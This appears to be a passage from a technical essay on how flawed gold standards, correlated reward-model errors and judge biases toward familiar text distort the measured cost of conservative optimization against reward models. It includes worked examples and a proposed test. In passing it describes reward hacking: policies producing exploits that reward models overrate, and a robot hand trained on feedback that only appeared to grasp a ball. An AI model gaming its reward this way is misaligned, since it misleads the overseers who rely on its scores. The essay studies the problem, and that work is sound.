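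Adding test prompts does not remove the distortion. If the true loss is 0.2 and the gold standard underrates the comparator by 0.3 relative to the cautious policy, the measured loss approaches −0.1 as the number of prompts grows. A larger study then gives stronger statistical evidence for the wrong sign. Schultzberg (2026) makes the same point in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* about companies that use a language-model judge to decide whether to release a product change.

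When a judge marks answers right or wrong, its errors distort the measured loss even if its error rates are the same for both policies. If it accepts a share T of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, a policy with true accuracy p has a measured accuracy of F + (T − F)p. The measured loss is then the true loss multiplied by T − F. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.2, a true loss of 5 points is measured as 3.5 points.

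If the judge's error rates differ between the two policies, the measured loss can even have the wrong sign. Suppose the comparator's true accuracy is 60 per cent and the cautious policy's is 55 per cent. The judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong answers from both policies and 90 per cent of the cautious policy's right answers, but only 80 per cent of the comparator's right answers, perhaps because they use unusual methods. The measured accuracies are then 56 per cent for the comparator and 58.5 per cent for the cautious policy, so caution appears to raise accuracy by 2.5 points when it actually lowers it by 5.

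In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) found that two standards ranked a pair of customer-service agents in opposite orders. A reference check of the final database scored one agent nine points higher, but one language-model judge ranked the other agent higher because the judge penalized a procedural habit that the check did not cover. Which standard was mistaken depends on whether the habit matters.

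### The three answers under a flawed gold standard

In the earlier three-answer example, the minimum rule always picks the familiar A, while the mean rule picks the exploit C on a fraction q of prompts and the excellent B on the rest. The true loss from using the minimum rule is 3 − 7q.

Now let the gold standard score A correctly, at 6, but give B 7 instead of 9 and C 4 instead of 2. The mean rule appears to earn

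7(1 − q) + 4q = 7 − 3q

and the measured loss is 1 − 3q. At q = 0.2 this is 0.4 instead of 1.6. The gold error is −2 on the 80 per cent of prompts where the mean rule picks B and +2 on the 20 per cent where it picks C. That averages −1.2, which is exactly the missing amount.

The measured loss reaches zero at q = 1/3, but the true loss reaches zero only at q = 3/7. Between those two values, the measured loss has the wrong sign, so caution appears to help when it actually reduces the true value. At q = 0.4, for instance, the study would report a gain of 0.2 when there is a loss of 0.2.

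The two scoring mistakes work in opposite directions:

| Loss from the minimum rule | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Measured, if the gold standard only underrates B | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Measured, if it only overrates C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Measured, if it does both | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

If the gold standard underrates unfamiliar excellence, it hides the loss. If it overrates exploits, which happens when it has the same blind spots as the reward models, it makes the bold rule look better and inflates the measured loss. At q = 0.5 the two errors cancel, and the measured loss is correct by luck. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that some raw comparisons of two models on law and engineering questions were accurate only because the judge's errors on the two models nearly cancelled. With another judge, the errors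 on the law questions cancelled less fully, and the comparison gave the wrong sign for a true gap of 2.6 points.

Pure noise in the gold standard averages out for rules that never see the gold scores, but not for an oracle, which picks the response with the highest gold score. If the noise is normally distributed with the same variance as true value, and the truly best response lies M standard deviations above the average, the oracle's choice appears to lie 1.41M standard deviations above the average but really lies 0.71M above. A researcher can remove the exaggeration by choosing the oracle's response with one gold model and scoring it with another whose errors are independent, though the result understates what a perfect oracle would obtain.

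### Gold models that share the reward model's errors

Optimization favours responses that the reward model overrates. If the gold model overrates the same responses, they look like real improvements. Suppose true value, the reward model's error and the gold model's error are all normal with equal variance, and the two errors have a correlation ρ with each other but none with true value. Selecting by the reward model's score then adds ρ units of gold error for every unit of true value, so the measured gain is 1 + ρ times the true gain. For example, the true gain from best-of-10 to best-of-1,000 is 1.2 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.5, the measured gain would be 1.8, and a developer who had stopped at 10 draws would overestimate the loss by half.

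The simulation by Gao and colleagues has no gold error, because its gold scores define the truth. Error enters when someone applies the results to people, because labels can differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, since their setup leaves out the overoptimization that results. They mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. If less conservative policies learn more tricks of this kind, the simulation overstates how much true value is lost by limiting optimization. They also warn that the results may not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated. Their gold model and proxies all use the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make similar errors on unfamiliar text.

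Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much a common origin matters. For each task and model size, their 25 reward models came from five pretraining runs, which differed in random seed and so in the sample of training text. They fine-tuned the result of each run five times on the same preference data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice:

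| Scored by | Average score of the chosen summary | Gain over a single draw |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model that chose it | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Reward models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Reward models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 | 1.68 |

The gain would therefore have been 17 per cent larger if measured with a gold model from the same pretraining run rather than a different one. Even the lower figure may be too high, because all the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same preferences. The gap between the last two rows was 0.21 at 220 million parameters, 0.40 at 770 million and 0.28 at 3 billion, so larger models did not remove it.

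Training the gold model on the same preference data as the reward models can distort the measured loss in the same way. In the paper's dialogue task, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data contained a list. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the outputs did, whether the policy was trained against the ensemble or against any one of three of its members. A gold model fine-tuned on the same preferences might well have learned to favour lists too, and a penalty that suppressed them would then appear to lose value.

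Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-N results also contain a direct measurement of value forgone, because they applied both the mean and the minimum to the same five reward models. The gold scores below come from T5-XXL, a larger model trained on the same preferences, and each ensemble combines five pretraining runs:

| Task and size of reward models | Mean | Minimum | Measured value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
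| Summaries, 220 million | −0.130 | −0.086 | −0.044 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 0.549 | 0.475 | 0.074 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 0.831 | 0.735 | 0.096 |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.067 |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 0.847 | 0.770 | 0.077 |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 0.932 | 0.858 | 0.074 |

Conservative optimization lost value in five of the six cases. But the mean probably follows what the five models' scores have in common more closely than the minimum does, and that includes shared errors as well as real quality. If T5-XXL has the same errors, it cannot distinguish them from quality, so the true loss may be smaller than the loss in the table.

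### When a noisy gold standard looks like shared error

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to average several. Afrin and Shihab express how much this helps as an effective number of judges. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation ρ, averaging them reduces error only as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. Their panel of four reward models from three model families was worth about 1.5 by this measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine language-model judges, which makes them worth about 2.2. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

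Afrin and Shihab also compared panels of one and four reward models on best-of-32, using responses from two small language models. A separate Llama-based reward model served as the gold standard. With the larger panel, the average score overstated the chosen response by less, falling from 1.19 to 0.80 for one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The chosen response's shortfall from the candidate the gold model scored highest fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The panels differed in which reward models they included as well as how many, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of panel size.

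Estimating the correlation requires a gold standard, whose errors distort the estimate. The researcher subtracts the gold score from each reward model's score and treats the remainder as that model's error. But the remainder also includes the gold standard's error with its sign reversed, which is the same for every reward model. Noise of variance τ² in the gold standard therefore adds τ² to the variance of the apparent shared error and leaves the disagreement between the models unchanged. In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the averaged score had an error variance of 0.625, but measuring it against a gold standard with noise of variance 1 gave 1.626. A researcher could easily attribute the increase to the reward models and conclude that they support much less optimization than they do.

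Using two gold standards solves the problem if their errors are independent. The researcher computes the leftovers with each standard and takes the covariance between the two sets, in which independent noise averages to zero. In the same simulation, this gave 0.623. Two language models from different companies may not have independent errors, so Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing standards that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact answer checker and a reward model.

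### Re-scoring with other gold models

The easiest check is to rescore the stored responses with gold models from other families, trained on other preference data. Afrin and Shihab used two, built on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to score sets of eight responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics, the measured shortfall from the best response was 3.8 with one gold model and 6.1 with the other. On open-ended prompts, it was 4.0 and 7.3.

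Differences in scale may explain part of this, so it helps to standardize each gold model's scores first. But scale cannot explain why the two models ranked the responses so differently, with a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When two gold models tend to rank responses in opposite orders, at least one measures quality poorly, and a loss measured with either deserves little trust.

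Prompts with checkable answers can show how good a gold model is. On the mathematics questions where at least one of the eight responses was correct, one gold model ranked a correct response first 73 per cent of the time and the other 66 per cent. The ensemble under test did so 62 per cent of the time, so the gold models were not much better than the ensemble they were supposed to assess.

Exact answers can also replace the gold model. In another of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics questions. The cautious minimum rule was right on 10.8 per cent of the questions and the mean rule on 10.0 per cent, a difference of one question. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3 per cent of the questions it attempted, so the test could have detected only a large loss.

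The ranking of penalty strengths may depend on the gold model. In Eisenstein and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs with the 3-billion-parameter reward models, every ensemble scored highest under T5-XXL at the weakest KL penalty. They also used PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, to compare each policy's responses with the reference policy's. In these comparisons, win rates fell as the KL divergence grew. A stronger penalty would therefore count as a loss under T5-XXL but might count as a gain under PaLM-2.

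The same thing can happen in the three-answer example, with variance penalties of λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. At q = 0.4, their true values are 6.2, 4.4 and 6.0, while the flawed gold standard gives 5.8, 5.2 and 6.0. It ranks the strongest penalty first, although the weakest is best. At q = 0.2, the flawed standard ranks all three correctly, but the measured loss from the strongest penalty is only a quarter of the true loss. A ranking that stays the same across several gold models is therefore better evidence for the choice of penalty than for the size of the loss, and it is evidence for neither if all the gold models share an error.

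### Calibrating on human labels from both policies

A small set of human labels can catch errors that all the gold models share. The researcher uses the labels to estimate the comparator's average gold error minus the conservative policy's, then subtracts this difference from the measured loss. The same method can correct a language model's win rates.

Labels from only one of the policies can make matters worse. Return to the judge that accepts 90 per cent of the cautious policy's right answers, 80 per cent of the comparator's, and 20 per cent of wrong answers from either. If the researcher estimates the judge's error rates on the cautious policy and applies them to both, the comparator's estimated accuracy is

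(0.56 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.514

instead of 0.60. The corrected loss is −3.6 points, further from the true 5 than the uncorrected −2.5.

Li measured this effect on coding agents, using 20 pairs of successive versions, 250 programming issues and automatic tests as the reference. Applying error rates estimated on the older version raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Part of the increase comes from sampling noise, which the division magnifies even when the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. Labelling both versions directly avoids the problem, but using the judge then saves little work. With 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5 per cent, because two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

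In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) test whether a calibration fitted on one policy holds for others. They fit a curve that predicts trusted labels from a cheap judge's scores, then check whether its errors average zero on a small labelled sample from each other policy. On 4,961 prompts, the calibration passed for three policies similar to the original and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, where the trusted labels averaged 0.31 below the prediction. Without calibration, the usual 95 per cent intervals missed the true value in all 50 repetitions of the evaluation.

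The experiment's trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the results support the procedure but don't show that the labels are accurate. A deliberately unhelpful policy is also an easy case. A bolder version of a cautious policy may differ much less from the cautious one, and detecting a smaller average error takes more labels.

### Reporting a range

Some gold error always remains, because labelled samples are small and people make mistakes. A researcher can state limits on it and report every loss that is consistent with them. If the gold error on the comparator exceeds the gold error on the conservative policy by somewhere between a and b, then

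measured loss − b ≤ true loss ≤ measured loss − a

For the three answers at q = 0.2, the flawed gold standard gives a loss of 0.4, with negligible sampling error if there are enough prompts. A researcher without human labels might judge that the gold standard could underrate the comparator by up to 1.5 points relative to the cautious rule, or overrate it by up to 0.5. The true loss then lies between −0.1 and 1.9. This range includes the true value of 1.6, but it also includes negative values, so the researcher cannot tell whether the cautious rule gives up any value.

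Human labels on 100 prompts reduce the uncertainty considerably. The gold standard's relative error is −2 on four-fifths of prompts and +2 on the rest, so its standard deviation is 1.6. If noise in the human scores has a standard deviation of 2 per prompt, the standard error of the correction is √(1.6² + 2²)/10, or about 0.26. In a typical sample, the corrected loss would be near 1.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.1 to 2.1.

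Raters may also misjudge the two rules unequally. If they underrate the comparator by up to 1 point or overrate it by up to 0.5, the range of possible losses widens to between 0.6 and 3.1. Caution gives up some true value throughout that range. The loss could be zero or negative only if raters overrated the comparator by at least 1.1 points. Reporting that threshold lets readers who trust the raters less apply their own limits.

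In best-of-N, the maximum error in the measured loss is smaller when the two rules often pick the same response, because the gold standard's error on that response cancels when the scores are subtracted. If every gold score is within 1 point of the true value, the measured loss can be off by up to 2 points when the rules always pick different responses, but by at most 0.6 points when they differ on 30 per cent of prompts.

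For right-or-wrong judgements, the limits apply to T and F, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does for language-model labelling. In the earlier example, the measured accuracy was 56 per cent for the comparator and 58.5 per cent for the cautious policy. If T is between 0.75 and 0.9 and F is between 0.15 and 0.25 for each policy, the comparator's true accuracy is between 48 and 68 per cent and the cautious policy's is between 52 and 73 per cent. The loss is therefore between −25 and 17 points.

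Assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both policies narrows this range to between −5.0 and −3.3 points, which looks decisive but excludes the true loss of 5. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) warns more generally that tighter limits on a judge's error make a test more powerful but can invalidate it if the real error lies outside them.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a judge's scores only where the calibration labels cover the system under test, and reporting a set of values elsewhere. With plenty of labels from the cautious policy alone, a researcher would know that policy's accuracy is 55 per cent, but only that the comparator's is between 48 and 68 per cent. The researcher would then report a loss between −7 and 13 points.

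## Whether judges and reward models credit unfamiliar excellence

How wide such a range must be depends on whether judges underrate outputs that are excellent but unfamiliar. Researchers rarely know the true value of such outputs, so most of the evidence is indirect and compares judges' choices with how predictable a text is or how novel an idea is. Much of it suggests that judges prefer the familiar, but the strength of that preference varies, and some judges tend to prefer the unfamiliar.

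### Human raters and typical text

Psychological experiments have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to find easily read statements more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether this affects the ratings used to train reward models. They write the reward that human ratings imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

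Here r_true is the response's real usefulness, ε is noise, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives the response. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful responses gets the higher reward.

The HelpSteer dataset has separate ratings for the correctness and the helpfulness of each response. Researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and used two base models to measure how typical each response was. The estimates of α, the weight of typicality in the helpfulness ratings, were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, so it got the higher rating about 59 per cent of the time. To have an even chance, the less typical response would have to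 be good enough to win about 59 per cent of comparisons if typicality had no effect.

Two equally correct responses can still differ in merit. The more typical one may be clearer or better organized, which a helpfulness rating should reward, so part of α may reflect real quality. But raters may also mark unusual responses down for correctness, and matching pairs on the correctness rating would then hide part of the bias.

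Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets, without matching for correctness. The preferred response was the more typical one in 51.6 to 61.7 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. The standard error is about one point, so the lowest figure is barely distinguishable from chance. GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets, so not all of these results reflect human preferences.

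A reward model that learns such preferences perfectly also learns the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this point and adds that collecting more preference data does not remove the problem. Under a KL penalty of weight β, Zhang and colleagues show, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose that α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, so γ is 1.5. If one response is 100 times as probable as an equally good rival under the reference policy, it becomes 1,000 times as probable after training. Lowering β to 0.05 raises γ to 3 and the ratio to a million. (The HelpSteer estimates of α don't fit directly into this formula, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses that of the whole response.)

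A weaker KL penalty can therefore make a policy choose more conventional responses among equally good ones, although the less cautious policy is usually expected to produce more unfamiliar work. If both the reward model and the gold standard are biased toward typical text, the gold standard may overrate the less cautious policy and exaggerate the value given up by caution. A researcher has to check which policy's outputs are more unusual before predicting the direction of the error.

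### Language-model judges and familiar wording

A language model used as a judge may favour text that resembles its own. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared eight such judges with people, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues in which a person had compared two models' responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5 per cent when they preferred the other. The difference, 52 points, is the paper's measure of self-preference, and GPT-4's was the largest of the eight.

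This measure can be large even for an unbiased judge. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs behind these figures, or 88 per cent. Suppose that GPT-4's response is really better in 95 per cent of pairs, and that people and the judge each identify the better response 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. People would then prefer GPT-4's response in 86 per cent of pairs. The judge would agree with them in 90 per cent of those pairs and 36 per cent of the rest. This gap of 54 points would arise without any self-preference, because people would have chosen the worse response in many of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's competitor.

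Wataoka and colleagues also examined perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Low perplexity means the wording is familiar to the model. Four of the six judges tested on this favored low-perplexity responses more strongly than human judges did. The effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written the response, which suggests self-preference may be mostly a preference for familiar text. Judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families also responded to perplexity more strongly than people did.

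Random human errors could also explain some of this difference, since they pull human win rates towards 50 per cent at every level of perplexity. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, and all these judges are now old, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current judges.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a newer judge, M-Prometheus-14B, on pairs of answers in different languages. The judge's preference had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in log-perplexity, so that difference would account for 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Correcting for perplexity alone would therefore leave a bias against Chinese answers.

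Familiarity also depends on which model is the judge. The conservative policy's wording is likely to be familiar to a judge from the same model family as the reference policy, so that judge may understate the value given up. Both policies' wording might be equally unfamiliar to a judge from another family.

### Weak agreement on open-ended answers

When a prompt has many good answers, judges often disagree about which is best. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. They then compared the average preference with automatic scores, including the probability that ordinary language models give each response. The rank correlations were:

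| Source of the score | All 500 pairs | The 300 pairs most similar in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Six reward models | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with two rubrics | 0.17 and 0.24 | 0.14 and 0.18 |
| Probability under 56 language models | 0.31 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.33 |

If the score differences are roughly normal and centred on zero, a correlation of 0.24 means the judge and the average person pick the same response about 58 per cent of the time, and a correlation of 0.40 means they do so about 64 per cent of the time.

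Plain probability tracked human preference better than five of the six reward models did. A human preference for typical text would produce this result, but the more predictable responses may also have been better. Replacing people in a study with one of those five reward models would not necessarily remove the bias, and it would add a lot of noise.

Jiang and colleagues emphasize that agreement falls when people consider the responses similar in quality. Part of that fall is unavoidable. Suppose a judge's score is the human score plus noise, where human scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores is then 0.45. Among responses whose human scores have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.24, although the judge is just as accurate.

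Weak agreement also doesn't show which outputs a judge underrates. The average human preference is an imperfect standard, because it can hide work that some readers love. If everyone rates one response 4 out of 5, while half of the raters give another response 5 and the other half give it 3, both responses average 4. But the raters who gave the second response a 5 lose something if conservative optimization removes it.

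In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the best-known claim of Jiang and colleagues, that different language models give very similar answers. They challenge three results about this similarity and its remedies, but not the comparison with human ratings.

### Expert reviewers and novel proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied how expert reviewers judge unfamiliar work in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field of endocrine-related disease and randomly assigned each one 15 of the 150 proposals. Reviewers and authors did not know each other's identities.

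Reviewers scored proposals lower when the subject was closer to their own expertise. The difference was 1.1 points on a ten-point scale across the range of closeness in the study. Because reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, this is good evidence that closeness caused the lower scores. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more of a proposal's flaws. The pattern did not fit the other explanation, that reviewers were protecting their own interests.

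Highly novel proposals also scored lower, by a comparable amount. This fits the idea that reviewers misjudge work outside the established way of thinking, but it is weaker evidence because novelty can't be assigned at random. The researchers tried to account for other differences between proposals but could not rule out that very novel projects have worse prospects. Among the less novel proposals, however, scores rose with small increases in novelty.

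If the same specialist scores both policies' outputs and is generally harsh, both scores fall by the same amount, so the difference between them, the value forgone, is unaffected. But if the specialist marks outputs down for being novel, the policy with more novel outputs loses more points, which distorts the measured value forgone.

Harsher scores may be just as accurate as more generous ones. Ranking the proposals by the scores of the closest experts would have moved them by more than 30 places on average. Boudreau and colleagues found signs that this ranking was more meaningful than one averaged over larger groups of less expert reviewers, especially among the best proposals. The reviewers were also assessing plans, whose results were still unknown. Experts have more evidence when they judge a finished proof or program, so the penalty for novelty may be smaller there.

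### When judges overrate the unusual

Three of the eight models that Wataoka and colleagues tested tended to underrate their own responses compared with human judgments, and two of the six in the perplexity test showed no clear preference for familiar text in at least part of the analysis. Earlier work they cite found that language-model judges favour longer responses. An elaborate, unusual response could therefore gain more from its length than it loses from its unfamiliar wording.

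Outsiders can also be too generous. In the grant competition, the reviewers furthest from a proposal's subject gave it the highest scores, presumably because they missed problems a specialist would have seen. The reviewers were all researchers, so the experiment does not show how a lay reader would compare with an expert. The two may err in opposite directions. An expert may recognize that a strange three-line proof is correct and that an impressive long one has a gap, while a lay reader distrusts the short proof and believes the long one.

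If a judge cannot tell excellent answers from exploits, the measured loss stays the same however often exploits occur. In the earlier three-answer example, suppose a lay judge correctly scores the familiar answer at 6 but gives 7 to both the excellent answer and the exploit. The measured loss from the cautious minimum rule is then always 1, while the true loss falls from 1.6 when exploits occur on 20 per cent of prompts to −1.2 when they occur on 60 per cent.

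Models may also produce too much variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some models' outputs are more diverse than the human writing they are meant to match. A conservative rule that removes part of that excess may lose nothing of value, and a judge who marks the excess down may be right.

### Why one correction is not enough

A small human-labelled sample can correct an error that is the same for every unfamiliar output, but the evidence suggests that the error varies with the answer's language in *Fairness or Fluency?* and with the reviewer's field in the grant competition. The share of typical winners also differed between Zhang and colleagues' datasets, although those datasets had different annotators as well as different tasks.

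Suppose that a comparator gives excellent, unfamiliar answers in two fields, and that caution replaces each one with a familiar answer worth two points less. The judge underrates the unfamiliar answers by 1 point in mathematics and 4 points in fiction, and scores the familiar ones correctly. From a labelled sample split equally between the fields, the researcher estimates an average error of 2.5 points and adds it to every measured loss:

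| | Mathematics | Fiction | Equal mix | 80% mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True loss | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Measured loss | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Measured loss plus 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The correction works only for the mix of prompts the researcher used to estimate it. On a mix with more mathematics, it overstates the loss by 0.9 points. A developer who used the corrected figures to set the penalty separately in each field would relax it in mathematics and keep it in fiction, although the penalty sacrifices the same amount of true value in both.

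The same problem affects comparisons between penalties. If one penalty mostly removes unusual proofs and another mostly removes unusual stories, the second would look better in the corrected figures even when the true losses are equal. Separate corrections for each field would solve this, but each needs its own labelled sample, and the number of samples multiplies quickly if language, style and the judge's expertise also matter. A uniform error of any size would be easier to correct than a smaller one that varies in unknown ways.

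### A test with independently verified outputs

A study can measure the uneven error by starting from outputs whose excellence can be established without the judge. These could be proofs that a proof checker accepts, programs whose running time a benchmark measures, or ideas that specialists came to accept after years of evidence.

Identifying excellent work by its later acceptance can take a long time. The World Economic Forum (2016) summarized a study of 773,311 research articles from 2001, which found that highly novel papers often drew few citations for a long time and had more impact later. A test that defined excellence by early citations would therefore exclude some of the work it was meant to include. But if the test waits for later acceptance, a once unusual idea may have become familiar by the time a language-model judge was trained. Test cases for these judges need to be recent,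 or obscure enough to be missing from their training data.

The researcher then grades each output by how unusual its method or idea is, for instance by counting how often each idea appears among many responses to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the ideas in 750 metaphors about time. About 80 per cent of the responses compared time to a river, and only 3 per cent to a glacier. Some responses offered several metaphors, which made rare ideas look more common, so the count should include only responses that give just one.

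Counting ideas is safer than scoring the similarity of texts. Schaeffer and colleagues paired responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still exceeded the similarity score that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

The researcher should compare each unusual excellent output with two other responses to the same prompt. One is familiar and equally good, and the other is equally unusual but has a verified flaw, such as a false step in a proof. All three should have about the same length, format and language, so that the judge's reaction to those features isn't mistaken for a reaction to novelty. The judge scores each output without knowing which is which. For both the conservative rule and the unpenalized rule, the researcher also records how often each output is rejected, meaning ranked below an ordinary, acceptable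 response to the same prompt.

The results might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and the ordinary response has a true value and a gold score of 6:

| Output | True value | Average gold score | Rejected by the conservative rule | Rejected by the unpenalized rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, familiar and excellent | 9 | 8.8 | 10% | 8% |
| Mathematics, unusual and excellent | 9 | 8.0 | 45% | 15% |
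| Mathematics, unusual and flawed | 3 | 4.5 | 85% | 60% |
| Programming, familiar and excellent | 9 | 8.9 | 10% | 8% |
| Programming, unusual and excellent | 9 | 6.0 | 50% | 20% |
| Programming, unusual and flawed | 3 | 4.0 | 90% | 60% |

The gold standard scores an excellent proof 0.8 points lower if it is unusual and an excellent program 2.9 points lower, so no single correction would suit both fields. It also scores unusual flawed outputs 1 to 1.5 points too high. Researchers who left out flawed outputs would miss this and might recommend raising the scores of all unusual outputs, including exploits.

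For every 100 unusual excellent outputs in either field, the conservative rule rejects 30 more than the unpenalized rule does. Each of these rejections replaces an output worth 9 points with one worth 6, for a loss of 90 points. If the rejected outputs have typical gold scores for their group, the gold standard records a loss of 60 points in mathematics and none in programming.

Caution also adds true value by rejecting flawed outputs. For every 100 flawed programs, it rejects 30 more than the unpenalized rule does, which gains 90 points of true value, 60 of which appear in the gold-standard scores. If excellent and flawed unusual programs were equally common, the gains and losses in true value would cancel, but caution would still appear helpful under the gold standard. The net effect in practice depends on how often each kind of output occurs, which can't be estimated from the test set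 because the researcher chose its contents.

One hundred sets per field would be enough to detect effects of this size if the difference in gold score between the familiar and the unusual excellent output has a standard deviation of 2 points. Each field's average would have a standard error of 0.2, and the 2.1-point gap between the two fields would be more than seven times its own standard error. The researcher should run the test separately for each judge and assign human reviewers at random, as Boudreau and colleagues did, so that a specialist's general severity isn't mistaken for a reaction to novelty.

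The test's main weakness is that verifiable excellence may not resemble the unverifiable kind. A sceptical judge can check an odd proof step by step and be convinced by it. Judges can't check an original poem or an unusual piece of advice this way, so they may rely more on familiarity and underrate it by more than the test suggests. The error could also be smaller, since readers often expect a poem to surprise them.

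A test set based on later consensus excludes excellent work that nobody ever recognized. Judges probably underrate that work the most, so the measured error would be too small.

A researcher can partly examine the first problem by having judges score the verified outputs but giving only some of them the means to check those outputs. For instance, some reviewers of a program could see its measured running time while the rest see only the code. If hiding the measurement lowers the scores of unusual programs much more than those of familiar ones, the error is likely to be larger wherever no measurement exists.
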